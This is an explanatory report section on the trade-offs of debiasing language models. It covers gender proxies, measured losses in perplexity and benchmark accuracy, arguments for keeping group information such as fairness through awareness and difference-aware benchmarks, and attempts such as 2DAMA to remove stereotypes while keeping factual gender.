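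Many weak proxies can together predict gender well. Suppose a biography contains independent clues, each correct about gender 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine clues is right 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 clues about 98% of the time. Real clues overlap, so combining them helps less, but a biography has hundreds of words that could serve as clues. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender better than chance after deleting names and gendered words.

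Deleting the proxies as well eventually removes information the task needs. When base rates differ, the correct answer is itself a proxy for group membership. For example, if there are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified, two-thirds of the qualified people are men. A representation that reveals who is qualified therefore also reveals something about gender, so making it independent of gender must reduce accuracy.

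### Measured losses in ability

In language models, the cost may also appear as a loss of general ability. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, measured this with perplexity, where a value of 30 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. They also fine-tuned the debiased models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. These are the results for gender debiasing of GPT-2:

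| Method | Perplexity | StereoSet gender score (50 is neutral) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 62.7 | 73.0 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 35.3 | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| Extra dropout | 37.4 | 63.4 | 73.2 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 42.5 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| SentDebias | 65.5 | 56.1 | 72.6 |
| Self-Debias | 31.9 | 60.8 | – |

SentDebias, which subtracts gender-related directions from the vectors, reduced the stereotype score most but more than doubled perplexity. A model that chooses at random also gets the ideal StereoSet score of 50, so part of the improvement may be lost ability. Self-Debias leaves the representations unchanged and lowers the probability of words that the model would use in a deliberately biased text. It reduced the stereotype score about as much as nullspace projection did but raised perplexity far less.

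Debiasing hardly changed GLUE scores. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn whatever debiasing removed. That would help preserve accuracy, but other experiments have shown that fine-tuning can bring back bias in the same way.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) offer a less reassuring explanation in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*: such benchmarks contain too few of the words that debiasing affects. If accuracy falls by 10 points on 5% of the examples and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by only half a point. In CoLA, a GLUE task about grammar, 174 of the 1,043 test sentences contain a female word and 96 contain an occupation.

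One study debiased BERT in three ways during fine-tuning and scored sentences with female words separately. With counterfactual augmentation, the CoLA score fell by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 on those sentences. In all 27 combinations of method and task, the change was worse for sentences with female words than for the whole test set. The other 26 differences were under a point, and one task had only 27 such sentences, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure. Part of the damage from augmentation probably comes from swaps that ignore context, such as "He gets pregnant".

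Recent studies of larger models show that the cost depends on the method:

- *Fairness Mediator* (2025) reports that counterfactual augmentation lowered LLaMA models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.83% on average, while its own method had almost no effect.
- In *BiasGym* (2025), adjusting internal vectors as the model ran caused no loss on MMLU, and switching off attention heads cost about 3%.
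- *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found tiny differences after preference training and ordinary fine-tuning, but a loss of general ability after editing the weights with a "task vector".
- In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), strengthening the neurons involved in recognising bias preserved reasoning ability better than two rival methods did.

The objection about rare words applies to most of these results too, since few general knowledge questions depend on gender or race.

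In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one kind of stereotype affects others. They ran 160 debiasing experiments on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and each experiment targeted gender, race, religion or profession. A score combining neutrality and coherence improved significantly on the targeted category in only 20.6% of cases, and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other categories. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models. The religion results are noisy because that test has only 78 items, but developers who reduce gender bias evidently need to check the other categories too.

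### Reasons to keep group information

The objections so far concern cost. A deeper one is that fair treatment can require knowing someone's group. Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment. If M(x) is person x's chance of a positive decision and d(x, y) measures how different two people are for that task, they require

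|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.05 could then differ by at most 5 percentage points in their chance of approval. This measure of similarity, d, is the "awareness" in the title, and it can take group membership into account. Suppose high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, and excellence in sport predicts it in another. A model that cannot tell the communities apart has to weight grades and sport the same way for everyone. If most of its data come from the first community, it will undervalue good applicants from the second. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying d is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and a biased d would give biased decisions.

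Other uses require the group information itself. Doctors use a lower haemoglobin threshold to diagnose anaemia in women than in men. A translator into German must render "the doctor" as either "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin", and a chatbot needs gender information to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

A model also needs to recognise a group to notice prejudice against it. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) consider it more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume the same of an atheist, because the first assumption repeats a stereotype. A content moderation system that treats the two assumptions alike will miss this difference in harm. To recognise the stereotype, the system even needs to have learned the association between Muslims and terrorism.

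Most tests of bias do not reward a model for recognising when groups should be treated differently. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. One asks which item a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. Wang and colleagues warn that existing debiasing methods can make models worse at such questions. Some of their other questions, such as whether to promote Black Americans' representation in an occupation, depend on values that a developer may not share.

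Models that fail these questions may still have the knowledge to answer them. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether the situation justified different treatment before answering. This two-step prompt beat four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The measure covers only questions where a difference matters, so a model that always distinguished between groups would also do well on it. In some of the open models, switching off the neurons most associated with recognising differences lowered the score by 17% on average, much more than switching off random neurons. If a developer had erased the group information, the model would have had little knowledge to use when answering the two-step prompt.

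The argument is weaker for a system with a narrow task. An auditor needs to know applicants' gender to calculate a true positive rate gap, but can keep that information in a separate file, so the hiring model's vectors do not have to contain it. A moderation or translation system cannot rely on a separate file, because it must work out the group from the text it is processing.

### Removing the stereotype alone

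Removing only stereotyped associations would keep useful group information, but it gives up the guarantee that Zemel and colleagues wanted. In a model with a single gender coordinate, "nurse" would move from +0.6 to 0, while "she" stayed at +1. Translation and moderation would still work, and the model would no longer make every nurse in its stories a woman. However, a vendor with biased task data can use the remaining gender information to teach the model the association again.

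In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) attempted this separation in Llama models with a method called 2DAMA. It builds on the erasure method LEACE and on their earlier method DAMA, which edits a model's weights to disconnect stereotypes in the prompt from gendered words in the output. 2DAMA compares the directions associated with stereotypes, from prompts about professions, with those associated with factual gender, from words such as "king" and "queen". It is meant to remove the stereotypical directions and keep the factual ones.

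The paper proves that erasing the stereotype signal leaves the factual signal intact if the two signals are conditionally independent given the vector and correlate with the vector along perpendicular directions. According to the paper, conditional independence is unlikely in a real model. "Nurse" and "queen" both make "she" more likely, so their representations probably overlap.

To measure the result, the researchers took the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after prompts about different professions and fitted

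difference = a_s × stereotype + a_f × factual gender + constant

Ideally, a_s would fall to zero and a_f would not change.

| Version | Llama 2 13B: a_s | Llama 2 13B: a_f | Llama 3 8B: a_s | Llama 3 8B: a_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.209 |

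In Llama 3, 2DAMA reduced the influence of stereotypes by 47% and of factual gender by 37%. It kept more factual gender than the other two methods but also more of the stereotype, as any weaker edit might. In Llama 2 13B it was somewhat more selective, with reductions of 51% and 36%. 2DAMA also lowered Llama 3's accuracy on two sets of science questions by 2.0 and 3.6 points.

Other methods have come closer to removing stereotypes while preserving the group information tested. Shan and Mueller removed features, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced training data. Both methods weakened occupational stereotypes in models that could still recognise people's groups. But none of these experiments removed a stereotype completely while leaving the group information untouched, and none tested whether the stereotype returned after further training on biased data.
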